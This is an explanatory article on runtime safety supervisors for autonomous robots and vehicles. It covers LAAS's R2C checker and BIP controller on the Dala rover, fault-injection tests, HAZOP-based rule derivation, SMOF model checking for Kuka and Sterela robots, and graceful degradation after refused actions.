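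If the supervisor replaces an unsafe action instead of only rejecting it, the system doesn't have to wait for a new request. The supervisor could reduce the requested 1.5 m/s to 1.36 m/s or switch to full braking. In the Simplex architecture, a complete backup controller supplies the replacement.

Switching to a fixed fallback is easy to build and check but can produce jerky motion. If the main controller keeps steering towards the edge of Ω and the fallback keeps steering away, control passes back and forth between them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore calls for rules about when the main controller may take over again.

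Choosing the closest safe action gives smoother behaviour but requires more of the supervisor. For a single speed limit, it only has to pick the lower of two numbers. If speed, steering and several obstacles interact, it has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. *Physical AI* points out that, besides a correct optimisation, the supervisor needs up-to-date state estimates, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for cycles in which the optimisation fails. All of this enlarges the program that engineers have to trust, although the original case for a safety bag was that this program could stay small.

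The closest action the supervisor allows may also be a poor substitute. If a car requests 60 km/h to overtake a lorry travelling at 50 km/h and the supervisor allows only 50, the car stays beside the lorry. This may break no rule, but no planner would have chosen it. If the supervisor refuses the request instead, the controller at least gets a signal that its plan has failed.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to leave more of the choice to the controller. The supervisor can list the safe actions before the controller chooses, so the controller never requests an unsafe one. Or the controller can submit a ranked list, from which the supervisor takes the first safe action, substituting its own only if none is safe. Both methods suit machines with few possible actions, such as opening or closing a valve. They also require a controller that can work with lists, whereas simply replacing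 unsafe actions works with any controller, even one that has no information about the supervisor.

Replacing unsafe actions can affect a controller that is still learning. Alshiekh and colleagues consider *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn a reward. If the supervisor replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the designers have to decide what reward the program gets for the unsafe request. They can penalize the request, which discourages such requests but does not guarantee that they stop. Or they can give the request the reward that the substitute earned, but then the program has no reason to avoid unsafe requests, and its final strategy may well include them. Either way, the supervisor has to stay in place after training.

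## How does the check work inside a robot's executive layer?

Within a few minutes, a planetary rover may drive, scan for obstacles, turn its camera mast and send pictures to an orbiter. An activity that is safe alone can do damage when combined with another. Driving at any speed while drilling, for example, could break the drill. So the supervisor of such a robot needs rules about which activities may start, in what order, and alongside which others, as well as limits on speed and distance.

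### Three layers and the boundary between them

According to Lussier and colleagues, developers of complex autonomous systems most often divide the software into three layers. The *decisional layer* plans how to achieve the mission's goals. The *executive layer* turns each step of the plan into a sequence of elementary actions and reacts when one of them fails. The *functional layer* reads the sensors and drives the motors, and must do so in real time.

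LAAS built its robots this way, including Dala, a research rover. If the goal is to photograph a rock, a planner called IxTeT schedules the trip and the picture. OpenPRS, the executive, then sends requests to set the driving speed, drive to the rock, turn the camera mount and take the picture. Each request goes to a *module*, a program that handles one piece of hardware or one function. The researchers build these modules with a tool called GenoM. A module reports back when its activity ends, but OpenPRS can send the next request before then, so activities can overlap.

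The boundary between the executive and functional layers is a good place for a veto because the planner and the executive can move the robot only by sending requests across it. The requests come from a fixed list, so designers can write rules that name them. Reports return across the same boundary, so a component there can also record what is running. Many mistakes also show up there because the executive uses a simplified picture of the robot and works on a different timescale from the modules, so it may request something that no longer fits what they are doing. Powell, Arlat and colleagues call such a request *untimely* in *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*.

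A supervisor at this boundary cannot check what happens inside the functional layer. *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, by Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues, describes a version of the rover Dala's software in which the navigation module computes a new speed ten times a second during a drive. It writes the speed to shared memory, where the wheel module reads it. None of this crosses the boundary, so if the navigation module avoids obstacles badly, the rover can hit a wall in the middle of an approved drive. A stopping-distance check would have to be closer to the motors.

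### How R2C checks a request

On the LAAS robots, a component called R2C performed the check at the boundary between layers. The name stands for "Request and Resource Checker", although Ingrand expands it as "Requests and Replies Checker" in *LAAS architecture*. Py and Ingrand (2004) write in *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots* that their execution controller acts as a "safety bag". Its main purpose is to catch mistakes in the layers above, such as a badly written OpenPRS procedure.

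R2C handles each request in the same way:

1. It intercepts the request, whether it comes from OpenPRS or from another module.
2. It compares the request with the designers' rules and with its own record of what the modules are doing.
3. If the request would lead to a forbidden state, R2C rejects it or stops a running activity that conflicts with it. Otherwise it forwards the request.
4. When a module reports back, R2C updates its record and passes the report on to OpenPRS.

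Designers write the rules in a language called ExoGEN. One of its basic tests checks past events, such as the last activity of a given type that finished successfully. Another checks whether a resource's value lies in a given range. *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues, 2013) gives the rule for GoTo, the request to drive to a point. The rover may not drive if it is finding its position with stereo cameras and the stereo module is off, meaning the module has never been started or has been stopped since its last start. It also may not drive if it is relying on GPS and reception is below 10%.

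A program then compiles the rules into a structure similar to an *ordered binary decision diagram*, a network of yes-or-no tests that always come in the same order. If stereo and GPS are the only two ways for the rover to find its position, the rule for GoTo becomes:

```
Does the rover use stereo positioning?
    yes:  Is the stereo module running?
              yes:  allow GoTo
              no:   forbid GoTo
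    no:   Is GPS reception at least 10%?
              yes:  allow GoTo
              no:   forbid GoTo
```

Three conditions have eight possible combinations of answers, but the diagram needs only three tests, because GPS reception makes no difference to a rover that uses stereo. R2C performs only two of them per request. If the diagram tested the stereo module first, GPS reception second and the positioning method last, it would need five tests, and some requests would require three. For large sets of rules, a bad order can make the diagram enormous.

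The diagram puts a firm limit on how long a check takes, because no path through it tests a condition twice. The worst-case time was much harder to predict for the rule engine in Elektra's safety channel. Py and Ingrand add that designers can examine the structure before the robot runs and prove properties about the order of events. An earlier LAAS tool, KHEOPS, had already compiled condition-and-action rules into a decision tree.

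### A conflict with an activity that is already running

The following invented sequence shows how the GoTo rule works during a drive.

1. OpenPRS selects stereo positioning and requests GoTo, but a procedure has forgotten to start the stereo module. R2C rejects the request, and the rover stays where it is.
2. OpenPRS starts the stereo module and requests GoTo again. R2C now has a start on record and no later stop, so it forwards the request and the rover drives off.
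3. Halfway there, another procedure requests that the stereo module stop, perhaps to save power. This would leave the rover driving without knowing where it is, so R2C stops GoTo.
4. OpenPRS receives a report that the drive has ended early and has to find another way to continue the mission.

In the third step, R2C stops the drive because the rule requires it to stop every running GoTo as soon as one of the forbidden conditions holds. It could in principle have rejected the request to stop the stereo module instead, and let the drive continue. The rule also works when there is no request to reject. If the rover is relying on GPS and reception falls to 8%, R2C stops the drive.

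Designers therefore have to decide in advance which activity gives way. Powell and colleagues distinguish five types of rule for two activities, x and y:

| Type of rule | What it requires | How the supervisor can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | x may start only if some condition holds | Reject x, or make the condition true first |
| Excluded start | x may not start while y is running | Reject x |
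| Excluded execution | x may not run when someone requests y | Interrupt x |
| Exclusion | y always has priority over x | Reject x if y is running, interrupt x if y is the new request |
| Mutual exclusion | x and y may never overlap | Reject the new request, or interrupt the running activity |

A supervisor could also hold a request in a queue until it becomes acceptable. Powell and colleagues consider this impractical because the delay could harm real-time performance.

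Whether the supervisor rejects a new request or interrupts the running activity depends on what the activities are for. On Dala, if OpenPRS requests a drive while the high-resolution camera is taking a picture, the supervisor rejects the drive, because movement would blur the picture. But if OpenPRS requests a transmission to the orbiter during a drive, the supervisor interrupts the drive. A request to stop the rover always has to take priority, because a supervisor that always favored running activities would reject the command to brake.

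### Building the rules into the modules

R2C kept its own record of the modules in the functional layer, and that record could differ from their actual state. For instance, if the stereo module failed and its report was late, R2C could approve a drive because its record still showed the module as working. R2C also could not control what a module did internally once it had accepted a request.

To deal with both problems, LAAS and Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, replaced R2C with a controller generated automatically from a model of the whole functional layer. They used a framework called BIP (behaviour, interaction, priority). A program translates each GenoM module into a set of small state machines. Designers then add safety rules as *connectors*, which define the steps these machines may take together and under what conditions.

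A program called the BIP engine runs the result in cycles. In each cycle, the state machines list the steps they are ready to take, and the engine works out which combinations the connectors allow, which rules out any forbidden combination. It then discards the combinations with low priority, selects one of the rest and executes it.

A rule usually needs two connectors. For example, Dala may not drive to a point (GoTo) until two earlier requests, SetParams and SetSpeed, have succeeded, because otherwise it could set off at an arbitrary speed. One connector starts GoTo if both requests have succeeded, and the other rejects it with a message giving the reason if either has not.

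Bensalem and colleagues use the same pattern to protect the battery. A connector adds the power a device needs to the total already in use and accepts the device only if the sum stays within the limit. If the limit were 100 watts and other devices were using 80, the connector would reject a device that needed 30.

The engine can also enforce rules about data that modules exchange directly, which R2C could not monitor. For example, a connector stops the wheels if the navigation module has not updated the speed for more than ten clock ticks. This prevents a rover from continuing to drive at the last computed speed after its navigation program freezes.

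Two conflicting requests can both pass the check if they arrive at the same moment. Suppose one module receives a request to drive while another receives a request to take a picture. If both checks run before either activity starts, both modules will still be idle, so both activities will start. Bensalem and colleagues prevent this with a lock that only one module can hold at a time, so the second check runs after the first activity has started.

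They call the resulting controller "correct by construction", which means that it enforces the rules in the model, not that those rules are right or complete. The new design also loses some of a safety bag's separation. R2C was a filter between two other parts of the software, whereas the BIP engine runs both the modules and the rules, so a mistake in the engine can affect both.

### When the rules block everything

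Every rule removes some of the steps a system can take. If the rules leave no step, the system is in *deadlock*. No connector can then act, including those that would stop the rover, so whether the wheels stop depends on the hardware.

Bensalem and colleagues searched for deadlocks with a program called D-Finder. Dala's functional layer has far too many states to examine one by one, so D-Finder computes conditions that every reachable state must satisfy. It then tests whether any state could meet these conditions and still leave the system without a next step. If no state could, a deadlock is impossible. Otherwise, the program tightens the conditions or tries to determine whether the system can reach that state.

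One of the deadlocks it found came from a safety rule that barred the navigation module from reading an obstacle map above a certain age, since an old map may not show a new obstacle. When the mapping module had finished its work and the map grew too old, the navigation module could not take its next step. All modules advanced on a shared clock, so the clock stopped too, and the mapping module, the only one that could have produced a new map, could not run.

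The researchers first added a connector to abort the drive whenever the map was too old. D-Finder still found a deadlock, because the connector had to abort the drive even when it was already being aborted, which was impossible. The working version aborts the drive if one is running and otherwise lets the navigation module continue with the old map.

After such corrections, D-Finder confirmed that each of 13 modules was free of deadlocks, taking between 14 seconds and 14 minutes per module. An improved version took about five minutes to check the connections among five modules, whose combined model has roughly 10<sup>90</sup> states. This is a strong result about the model, but the combined check covers only part of the functional layer.

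### Runs on the Dala rover

Py and Ingrand report that experiments on the LAAS robots confirmed their controller could catch design errors from the decisional components that would have been disastrous. Bensalem and colleagues tested the BIP controller by injecting faults during a complete mission on Dala. The engine prevented the unsafe situations and reported them to OpenPRS, which took corrective action. The test shows that the mechanism works on a real robot, but it does not measure how often the mechanism catches mistakes.

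The engine adds to the processor load. In a simple mission to one location and back, averaged over five runs, the BIP version used about ten times as much processor time as GenoM alone. Shortly before the end of the run, it took up 52% of the processors' capacity, compared with 6.3% for GenoM. The BIP version was only about four seconds slower on a mission of about four and a half minutes, because Dala spends most of its time moving and transmitting.

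The researchers excluded the load from the safety rules from these figures to make the comparison fair. The extra load came from the engine, which works out the possible steps in every cycle, even when there is nothing to do. Limiting its main loop to 25 cycles per second halved the load. The load could still be a problem for a robot with a small processor, especially after its designers add the rules.

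### What happens when requests come at the wrong time

Powell and colleagues tested the protection more systematically in 2012. They wrote one valid script in which Dala drives to several places, takes pictures and communicates with an orbiter. They then generated 300 faulty versions by randomly deleting a request, inserting an extra one or swapping two. OpenPRS rejected seven of them. The researchers ran the other 293 on a simulated Dala, because badly timed requests could have made the real robot dangerous.

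A separate program then compared the log of requests and replies with 21 safety rules, which fall into four families. A module must initialise successfully before it does anything else. Certain requests must interrupt certain activities. Some activities, such as GoTo, can start only after others have finished. Some activities may not overlap, so the latest request takes priority.

The researchers tested three versions of the functional layer. The first was GenoM alone, which has built-in protection for only the first two families. BIP-A was an early version of the BIP controller, and BIP-B was a later one with several corrections prompted by the tests on BIP-A. The researchers did not include R2C in the comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether the generated controller is safer than the checker it replaced.

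| Result | GenoM alone | BIP-A | BIP-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts that made the system hang | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| Scripts with at least one apparent missed violation | 74 | 40 | 11 |
| Scripts with at least one apparent needless intervention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scripts with none of these problems | 217 (74.1%) | 213 (72.7%) | 281 (95.9%) |
| Correct reactions when a rule required one, all rules | 93.1% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
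| The same, for activities that need others to finish first | 0% | 0% | 99.4% |
| The same, for activities that may not overlap | 0% | 100% | 100% |

GenoM enforced none of the rules in two of the four families. Its overall detection rate reached 93.1% only because most of the situations that called for a reaction involved the other two. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on which violations the testers provoke.

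BIP-A had slightly fewer clean scripts than GenoM, mainly because it hung so often. It also never enforced the rules about activities that need others to finish first, because someone had accidentally left the connector out of the model. Proving properties of a model does not help with a rule missing from it, but testing the running system exposed the omission.

Only one script made BIP-B hang, and it revealed a different problem. The code generator had a defect, so the running program did not faithfully implement the model that the researchers had proved correct.

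Powell and colleagues examined the 11 scripts with missed violations by hand and concluded that all the apparent misses came from delays in the log. For example, SetSpeed may finish just before a GoTo request reaches the navigation module. If the report from SetSpeed leaves the module just after the request arrives, the log shows GoTo first. The analysis then classifies the request as one that should have been rejected and counts the correct approval as a miss.

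The same delay can also make a real miss look like correct behaviour, and nobody would investigate a result that looked normal. Powell and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend observing extremely critical systems in more detail. Another weakness of the log analysis was that it counted some of GenoM's interventions as needless because they came from a feature the documentation did not mention.

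BIP-B's score probably also overstates its performance somewhat. Its developers had corrected it after the tests on BIP-A, and the researchers used the same 293 scripts for both. All the scripts were variations on a single mission, and they tested only the timing of requests, so a GoTo with a dangerous destination would not have counted as a fault. The experiment shows that adding rules at this level can stop many badly timed requests that GenoM alone lets through, but it is less clear how well BIP-B would do on a different mission.

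### Checking a spacecraft's commands twice

Operators prepare many of a spacecraft's commands on the ground, so they can check them before sending them. *Software Safety Supervision On-board Autonomous Spacecraft*, a European study, presents two general-purpose components. A "safety bag" on board monitors a set of safety properties while the spacecraft operates, and a "plausibility checker" on the ground helps validate procedures before operators upload them. The on-board computer interprets these procedures step by step, so operators can send new ones without replacing the flight software.

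One of Powell and colleagues' example safety rules shows why both checks are useful. An observation satellite should not fire its thrusters unless its camera lens is protected. A checker on the ground could find a procedure that fires the thrusters without first closing the lens cover, and operators could correct it before it did harm. But if the procedure is right and the cover jams in orbit, only an onboard check can detect that the lens is still exposed and block the thrusters.

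The ground checker has more time and computing power, and a needless rejection means little more than reviewing the procedure again. The on-board safety bag has current information about the spacecraft, but it may have to reject a command when no operator is in contact. Blocking the thrusters protects the lens, but it could also make the satellite miss a manoeuvre needed to stay in its orbit.

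## How are the safety rules found and tested?

A safety bag blocks only the actions its rules cover, and rules are easy to leave out, as the forgotten connector on Dala showed. The rule about the satellite's lens exists only because somebody thought about what the thrusters could do to it. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS describe the usual way of choosing rules for autonomous systems as ad hoc, so they developed a method that starts with a systematic search for possible accidents and ends with rules that a program has checked against a model of the machine.

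### From a possible accident to a rule

The search uses HAZOP (hazard and operability study). An analyst combines each step of the intended operation with guide words such as "no", "later" or "other than", and asks what would happen if the step went wrong in that way. The LAAS version, HAZOP-UML, takes the steps from diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software.

*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) applied HAZOP-UML to a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lights. People do this job at night, typically between 1 and 4 a.m. The robot has four wheels and carries its light sensor on a support at its side, which has to pass 15 to 20 centimetres above each lamp. The operator stands at the end of the runway and cannot see the robot in the dark.

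One step of the mission is to load a map. Combined with "other than", this step becomes "the operator loads the wrong map", and the robot may then plan a route through a prohibited zone. Masson recommends marking the zones so that the robot can detect them even with a wrong map, and monitoring the robot's distance from them. Another step is to follow the line of lamps. Combined with "no", this step becomes "the robot does not follow the line", and the robot may hit a lamp.

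The diagrams contained 47 messages and 24 conditions, which produced 1,623 deviations. The analysts interpreted 226 of these and gave 97 a severity above zero. The analysis produced a list of ten hazards. Masson left five of them to operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm which runway the robot will check, and one, debris on the runway, to the mechanical design. Masson assigned the remaining four to the supervisor: dangerous speed, entering a prohibited zone, hitting an obstacle, and being unable to clear the runway.

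Whether a supervisor can deal with a hazard depends on what it can measure and do. In 2011, Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues, in *Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne pour des systèmes autonomes* (defining safety rules for autonomous systems that can be checked online), turned this into a series of questions:

1. Can the supervisor observe the quantities that matter? If not, the designers have to look for additional sensors.
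2. Is there a value at which the danger is close but still avoidable? If the robot must never exceed 3 metres per second, for example, the supervisor could act at 2. This earlier threshold is the *safety trigger condition*.
3. If no such value exists, can the system break the condition for a short time without harm? The margin is then a period of time.
4. Is there an action that brings the system back to a safe state?

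The third question is necessary because a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether an arm is extended, has no intermediate value at which to act. If there is no margin of either kind, the designers need another mechanism, such as an interlock, or have to change the machine or the way people use it. Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues used this process to specify more than thirty rules for MIRAS, a robot that helps older people with walking difficulties to move about, stand up and sit down.

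The runway hazard shows that a rule can have little obvious connection to the accident that prompted it. If an aircraft has to make an emergency landing, the robot must not be in the way. The first plan was for the robot to drive off the runway by itself, but that would have meant certifying the navigation, the battery and everything else the escape depended on. Masson proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead. The operator then has to know where the robot is, and if the transmitted positions are reliable, only a lost connection can prevent that. So the rule became that the robot must not move while the connection is down.

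This rule doesn't refer to aircraft or runways, and a supervisor can check it easily. But it prevents a collision only if the operator can reach the robot in time, which the supervisor cannot ensure. Masson notes that no method exists for finding the right condition, so the analyst has to do it by hand.

Programs can also infer rules from recordings of a system in operation, for instance that a drone lands only when its platform is level. Masson considers this useful only in limited scenarios, because engineers first have to test the system extensively to get the recordings. Such a program could also infer a false safety rule from a coincidence in the tests.

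### Searching for rules with a model checker

Once the hazards are known, LAAS uses SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework, to find rules against them. It starts with a *safety invariant*, a condition that must hold at all times. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a factory robot with an arm on a mobile base. The robot avoids collisions by measuring the distance between its base and obstacles, so an arm extending beyond the base could hit somebody. The invariant is that the arm must not extend beyond the base while the base is moving faster than a certain speed.

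Suppose this limit is 0.5 m/s, and the designers have calculated that the supervisor must start braking at 0.4 m/s to stay below it. (The numbers are invented.) SMOF then needs only three ranges of speed and two positions of the arm, which gives six states:

| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 m/s | Safe | Safe |
| From 0.4 to just under 0.5 m/s | Warning | Warning |
| 0.5 m/s or more | Warning | Catastrophic |

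A *catastrophic* state breaks the invariant, and SMOF assumes that the robot cannot recover from it. A *warning* state is one from which the robot could reach a catastrophic state in a single step. Having the arm folded at a speed of 0.4 to 0.5 m/s is a warning state because the arm could extend just as the speed passes 0.5 m/s.

The designers also list the available interventions, along with what each does and the conditions under which it works. In Masson's version of the example, the brakes keep the speed from rising into the next range, but only if the supervisor applies them as soon as the speed enters the margin. An arm lock keeps a folded arm folded but does not help once the arm is extended.

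Choosing interventions takes care, because even stopping the robot can do harm. Masson cites a study which found that in most accidents between people and robots, the robot crushes the person against an object. If the supervisor only shuts the robot down, the person stays trapped.

A *strategy* assigns interventions to the warning states. For each of the three warning states, the supervisor could brake, lock the arm, do both or do nothing, so there are 4³ = 64 possible strategies. SMOF builds them up one warning state at a time and abandons a partial strategy when its tests show that it is not worth pursuing. The tests use NuSMV, a *model checker*, which is a program that determines whether a property holds for every sequence of states that a model allows. The safety property is

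AG ¬cata,

which means that on all paths (A) and at every point along them (G), the system is not in a catastrophic state.

Machin and colleagues model the main controller as able to request anything physically possible. A strategy that passes the check therefore protects against all of the controller's design faults, as long as the rest of the model is right.

### Why safety is not enough

A robot whose brakes are always on also satisfies AG ¬cata. To exclude such solutions, SMOF requires strategies to be *permissive*, meaning that they leave the robot able to do its work. SMOF has no information about what that work is, so by default it demands that the robot stay able to reach every state that is not catastrophic. For each such state *s*, the model checker tests

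AG EF s,

which means that from any point the robot can get to, there is some path (E) that eventually (F) leads to *s*.

If the brakes are the only intervention, the supervisor has to brake whenever the speed reaches 0.4 m/s, even if the arm is folded. Otherwise the robot could speed up with its arm folded, and the supervisor could not stop the arm from extending later, when it would be too late to brake. This strategy is safe, but the robot can never drive faster than 0.5 m/s, so it can't do a job such as carrying boxes across a factory at 1 m/s. SMOF rejects the strategy because the robot can no longer reach the state "fast, arm folded".

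Adding the arm lock solves the problem with two rules:

- If the arm is extended and the speed reaches 0.4 m/s, brake.
- If the arm is folded and the speed is 0.4 m/s or more, lock the arm.

The robot can now drive fast with its arm folded and use its arm when it is slow or standing still. Masson reports that this is the only strategy SMOF finds. Machin and colleagues modelled the brakes slightly differently and got three strategies. They chose the same one as Masson because it leaves only one state in which the robot cannot remain.

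The rules must still be copied correctly from the model checker into the supervisor. The slides *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) show a strategy for this example with the two interventions swapped. It brakes when the arm is folded and locks the arm when it is already extended. With these rules, a robot with an extended arm could accelerate into the catastrophic state. This is presumably an error in the slides, since NuSMV would have rejected the strategy, but a programmer could make the same error when copying rules into a real supervisor.

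### Results on industrial robots

The factory robot in the example came from Kuka, a German manufacturer. Its hazard analysis produced 100 deviations with a severity above zero, from which the researchers derived 13 invariants. According to Masson, the supervisor could handle seven of them. For the Sterela robot, she derived one invariant from each of the four hazards left to the supervisor. LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* lists a fifth, that the robot must not fall. Masson leaves that hazard to an operating rule for loading and unloading. LAAS also applied SMOF to a livestock-feeding robot made by Kuhn, but its summary doesn't give the number of invariants or rules.

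The following table shows what happened with seven of the invariants for the Kuka and Sterela robots.

| Robot | Invariant | Result at first | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuka | No extended arm at high speed | Safe with brakes alone, but not permissive | Added an arm lock |
| Kuka | No tilting of a box in the gripper | No safe strategy | Added a gripper lock, or allowed tilting in the storage area |
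| Kuka | No high speed with a box on the base | Safe, but slow even without a box | Assumed that only the robot loads boxes |
| Sterela | No excessive speed | One strategy: brake in the margin | Nothing |
| Sterela | No movement without a connection | One strategy: stop at once | Nothing |
| Sterela | No entry into prohibited zones | Safe, but not permissive | Accepted that the robot cannot restart by itself |
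| Sterela | No collisions | Safe, but unable to measure lamps | Added a sensor and a limit on turning |

Only the two simplest of the seven worked straight away. The researchers selected the Kuka examples from a longer list, so this result can't be read as a failure rate. But it does suggest that much of the method's benefit comes from exposing missing sensors and interventions while the designers can still add them. Masson worked with Sterela when such changes were still possible.

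In the tilted box case, no combination of the available interventions was safe. The boxes have open tops, so parts can fall out and hit somebody. The supervisor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not stop a gripper that was already tilted from picking up a box. One solution was to let the supervisor lock the gripper. The other was to apply the rule only outside the storage area, because Kuka considered parts falling from a low height there less dangerous. Masson regards weakening a safety requirement in this way as undesirable.

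The supervisor could keep the speed down by braking, but because a box might appear on the base at any moment, it would have to enforce the lower speed limit all the time. Machin and colleagues therefore assumed that only the robot's own gripper puts boxes on the base, and SMOF returned 32 strategies. They point out that these strategies do not cover a worker who ignores the regulations and puts a box there by hand.

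The hardest case was collision avoidance on the Sterela robot. Most machines can stay well away from their warning states, but this one has to work in them, with a lamp right underneath its sensor. A supervisor that stopped it near every obstacle would prevent it from measuring anything. The robot's original laser scanners could not distinguish a lamp, which can pass under the sensor, from a person, who cannot, so the designers added a scanner on the sensor's support that could. After several rounds of discussion with Sterela's engineers, they also gave the supervisor a way to stop the robot from turning towards the lamps.

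Masson first modelled a single obstacle as a point, which gave 16 warning states and a usable strategy. A more realistic model, with five zones around the robot that several obstacles could occupy at once, had 94 warning states. With two interventions, that allows 4<sup>94</sup> possible strategies, or more than 10<sup>56</sup>. A thorough search did not finish in a realistic time. A faster search, which can miss solutions, stopped after four minutes without finding any. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on the one from the simple model, and used NuSMV to confirm that it was safe and permissive.

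SMOF handles each invariant separately, so the resulting rules may conflict. Masson describes a car that has to brake when it gets too close to the car in front and speed up when the car behind gets too close. In dense traffic, both rules would apply. To find such conflicts, SMOF merges the models and checks whether incompatible interventions can occur together, but the designers have to specify some of the incompatible pairs themselves. The strategies for Sterela's four invariants passed this check.

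### When the rules are too strict

If SMOF finds no strategy, its only output is that none exists. The designers can then remove the permissiveness requirement and run the search again. If this search finds a strategy, the machine can be made safe, but only by restricting what it can do more than the requirement allowed. In a model with six states, the designers can see what the machine would lose by drawing a diagram. With dozens of states, Masson found this kind of analysis burdensome or impossible.

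She therefore added a way to diagnose strategies that are safe but too strict, by identifying the states the robot can no longer reach and the interventions responsible. For the arm with brakes alone, braking while the arm is folded prevents the robot from driving fast. The designers can then decide whether this limit matters.

If the factory never needs the robot to drive faster than 0.3 m/s, braking at 0.4 m/s doesn't interfere with its work, and nobody has to build a reliable arm lock. Masson lets designers replace the general requirement with a list of what the robot needs for its job, such as driving at its normal speed, driving slowly, folding its arm and extending it. With such a list, SMOF also accepts the strategy that uses only the brakes.

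A list of this kind also helps with Sterela's prohibited zones, where the only intervention is a full stop that leaves the robot near the edge of the zone until somebody moves it. Originally, the designers could get SMOF to accept this only by relaxing the requirement for every state, so that the robot had to be able to reach each state from its starting point but not necessarily after an intervention. The result didn't show whether the robot would lose access to one state or nearly all of them. With separate requirements, the designers can accept that the robot will not drive again after an emergency stop and still require its other functions.

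If the robot needs the missing states, it needs better interventions. Masson's procedure for suggesting them first searches for a solution using idealised "magical interventions". It then turns the ones in the solution into candidates, works out the conditions and effects of each, and lets the designers review them. The designers still have to decide whether anyone can build the candidate and make it reliable enough. A new intervention can mean a new actuator or more software that has to meet the same safety requirements as the supervisor.

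### The Safety-Bag in experimental cars

Researchers at Heudiasyc, a French laboratory with its own self-driving test cars, also began with a risk analysis but relied on tests with a real vehicle. *Ensuring the safety of autonomous demonstrator vehicles* (2015) concluded that experiments with the cars carried significant risks, and that an independent component called the Safety-Bag could considerably reduce their severity. *Risk reduction of experimental autonomous vehicles* added a severity scale and a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and what would happen as a result.

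An FMEA starts with failures in parts of the car, such as a sensor that stops sending data. HAZOP can start with the task of driving, so it can also find dangers that arise when no part breaks. From the two analyses, the researchers derived *safety necessities*, which play the same role as SMOF's invariants. The Safety-Bag checks some of them while the car is driving and can trigger or disable actions. The researchers left others out of the Safety-Bag to keep it simple enough to validate.

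In *Validation of Safety Necessities for a Safety-Bag Component in Experimental Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Brini, Crubille and colleagues tested two of the safety necessities by *fault injection*, deliberately introducing faults to see whether the protection works. They used a Renault Fluence converted for automatic driving and a vehicle-in-the-loop testbed, which combines a real car with simulated surroundings.

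These tests check whether the component detects a fault and acts on a physical car, which a model checker cannot do, but they cover only two safety necessities. The Heudiasyc papers describe the reduction in risk as "considerable" or "significant" in their abstracts, without a figure. If the researchers estimated this reduction by rating each failure again with the Safety-Bag in place, as is common in an FMEA, it reflects their judgement of what the component would prevent rather than a measured drop in dangerous events.

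In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu, Douthwaite and colleagues (2022) later used probabilistic model checking, which takes into account how likely events are, to generate a safety controller for a mobile robot that shares a prototype manufacturing cell with an operator. SMOF assumes that every possible step will happen at the worst time, so its safety result does not depend on probability estimates. A probabilistic method can compare controllers that are all imperfect, but its results are only as good as the probabilities the designers supply.

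### What a proof over the model covers

A SMOF proof shows that the machine will not break the invariant as long as it behaves as the model allows and the supervisor follows the rules. How far the proof applies to a real robot depends on which parts of the model are wrong.

Some mistakes in the model do not affect safety. If the designers forget that the robot cannot change its distance from a wall while standing still, the model contains movements that the real robot cannot make. Machin and colleagues point out that a strategy that is safe with these extra movements is also safe without them. But the permissiveness result may be wrong, because the only path to a state the robot needs might use one of the impossible movements. The supervisor could then block the robot's work, even though the model checker had approved the strategy.

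The opposite mistake, leaving out something that can happen, is dangerous. For instance, Masson assumes that all low obstacles near the Sterela robot are stationary, because otherwise no safe strategy would let the robot move close to them. This assumption holds for lamps but would fail for a hare on the runway.

The model also does not represent time. A step from one state to the next can take a millisecond or an hour, so the proof cannot show that a margin of 0.1 m/s is enough for braking. The designers have to calculate the margin separately, as in the stopping-distance example, and allow for the steepest slope the robot may encounter.

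Finally, Machin and colleagues assume that the supervisor has no faults and that its sensors are perfect. They wrote in 2014 that LAAS had not yet applied the method to real, complete systems, and that building a supervisor would show how to make the assumptions and the machine fit each other. Masson describes an accident that shows why the assumption about sensors matters. In 2016, a security robot made by Knightscope drove into a toddler at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley and slightly injured him. The child had fallen to the ground, where the robot could not detect him. A supervisor relying on the same sensors would have let the robot continue, even with a proven rule against driving into people.

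## How does a refused action lead to graceful degradation?

If the supervisor of a delivery robot refuses a request to drive at 1.5 m/s, the robot can still drive more slowly, take another corridor, deliver a different parcel first or wait. Because a veto rules out only the requested action, a safety bag might lead to *graceful degradation*, meaning the system continues with reduced service after a fault or refusal instead of failing.

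A refused action leads to graceful degradation only if a safe action is available at every moment, the supervisor reports the refusal up to the planner, and the planner can use the report.

A supervisor with several interventions can still run out of safe actions, because each intervention, such as Masson and colleagues' arm lock, works only in certain states.

If the supervisor doesn't report a refusal, the main controller may carry on as if the action had succeeded. For example, if the supervisor silently blocks the drive to room 12, the controller could count the drive as finished and tell the robot to unload its parcel in the middle of the corridor, which may not break any safety rule.

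The report also has to be in terms the planner can use. "Refused, 1.36 m/s is the limit" is useful to a program that chooses speeds, but not to a planner that works with rooms and parcels. For that planner, the executive layer has to translate the message into something like "this corridor is slow" or "this corridor is blocked".

In *Enhancing robot autonomy*, a research poster from Lund University, Rizwan argues that current safety behaviours prevent immediate harm but disrupt the robot's work by making it stop or return to a safe state. She proposes a monitor that both keeps the robot safe and guides the planner in recovering.

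### One refusal, from a retry to a full stop

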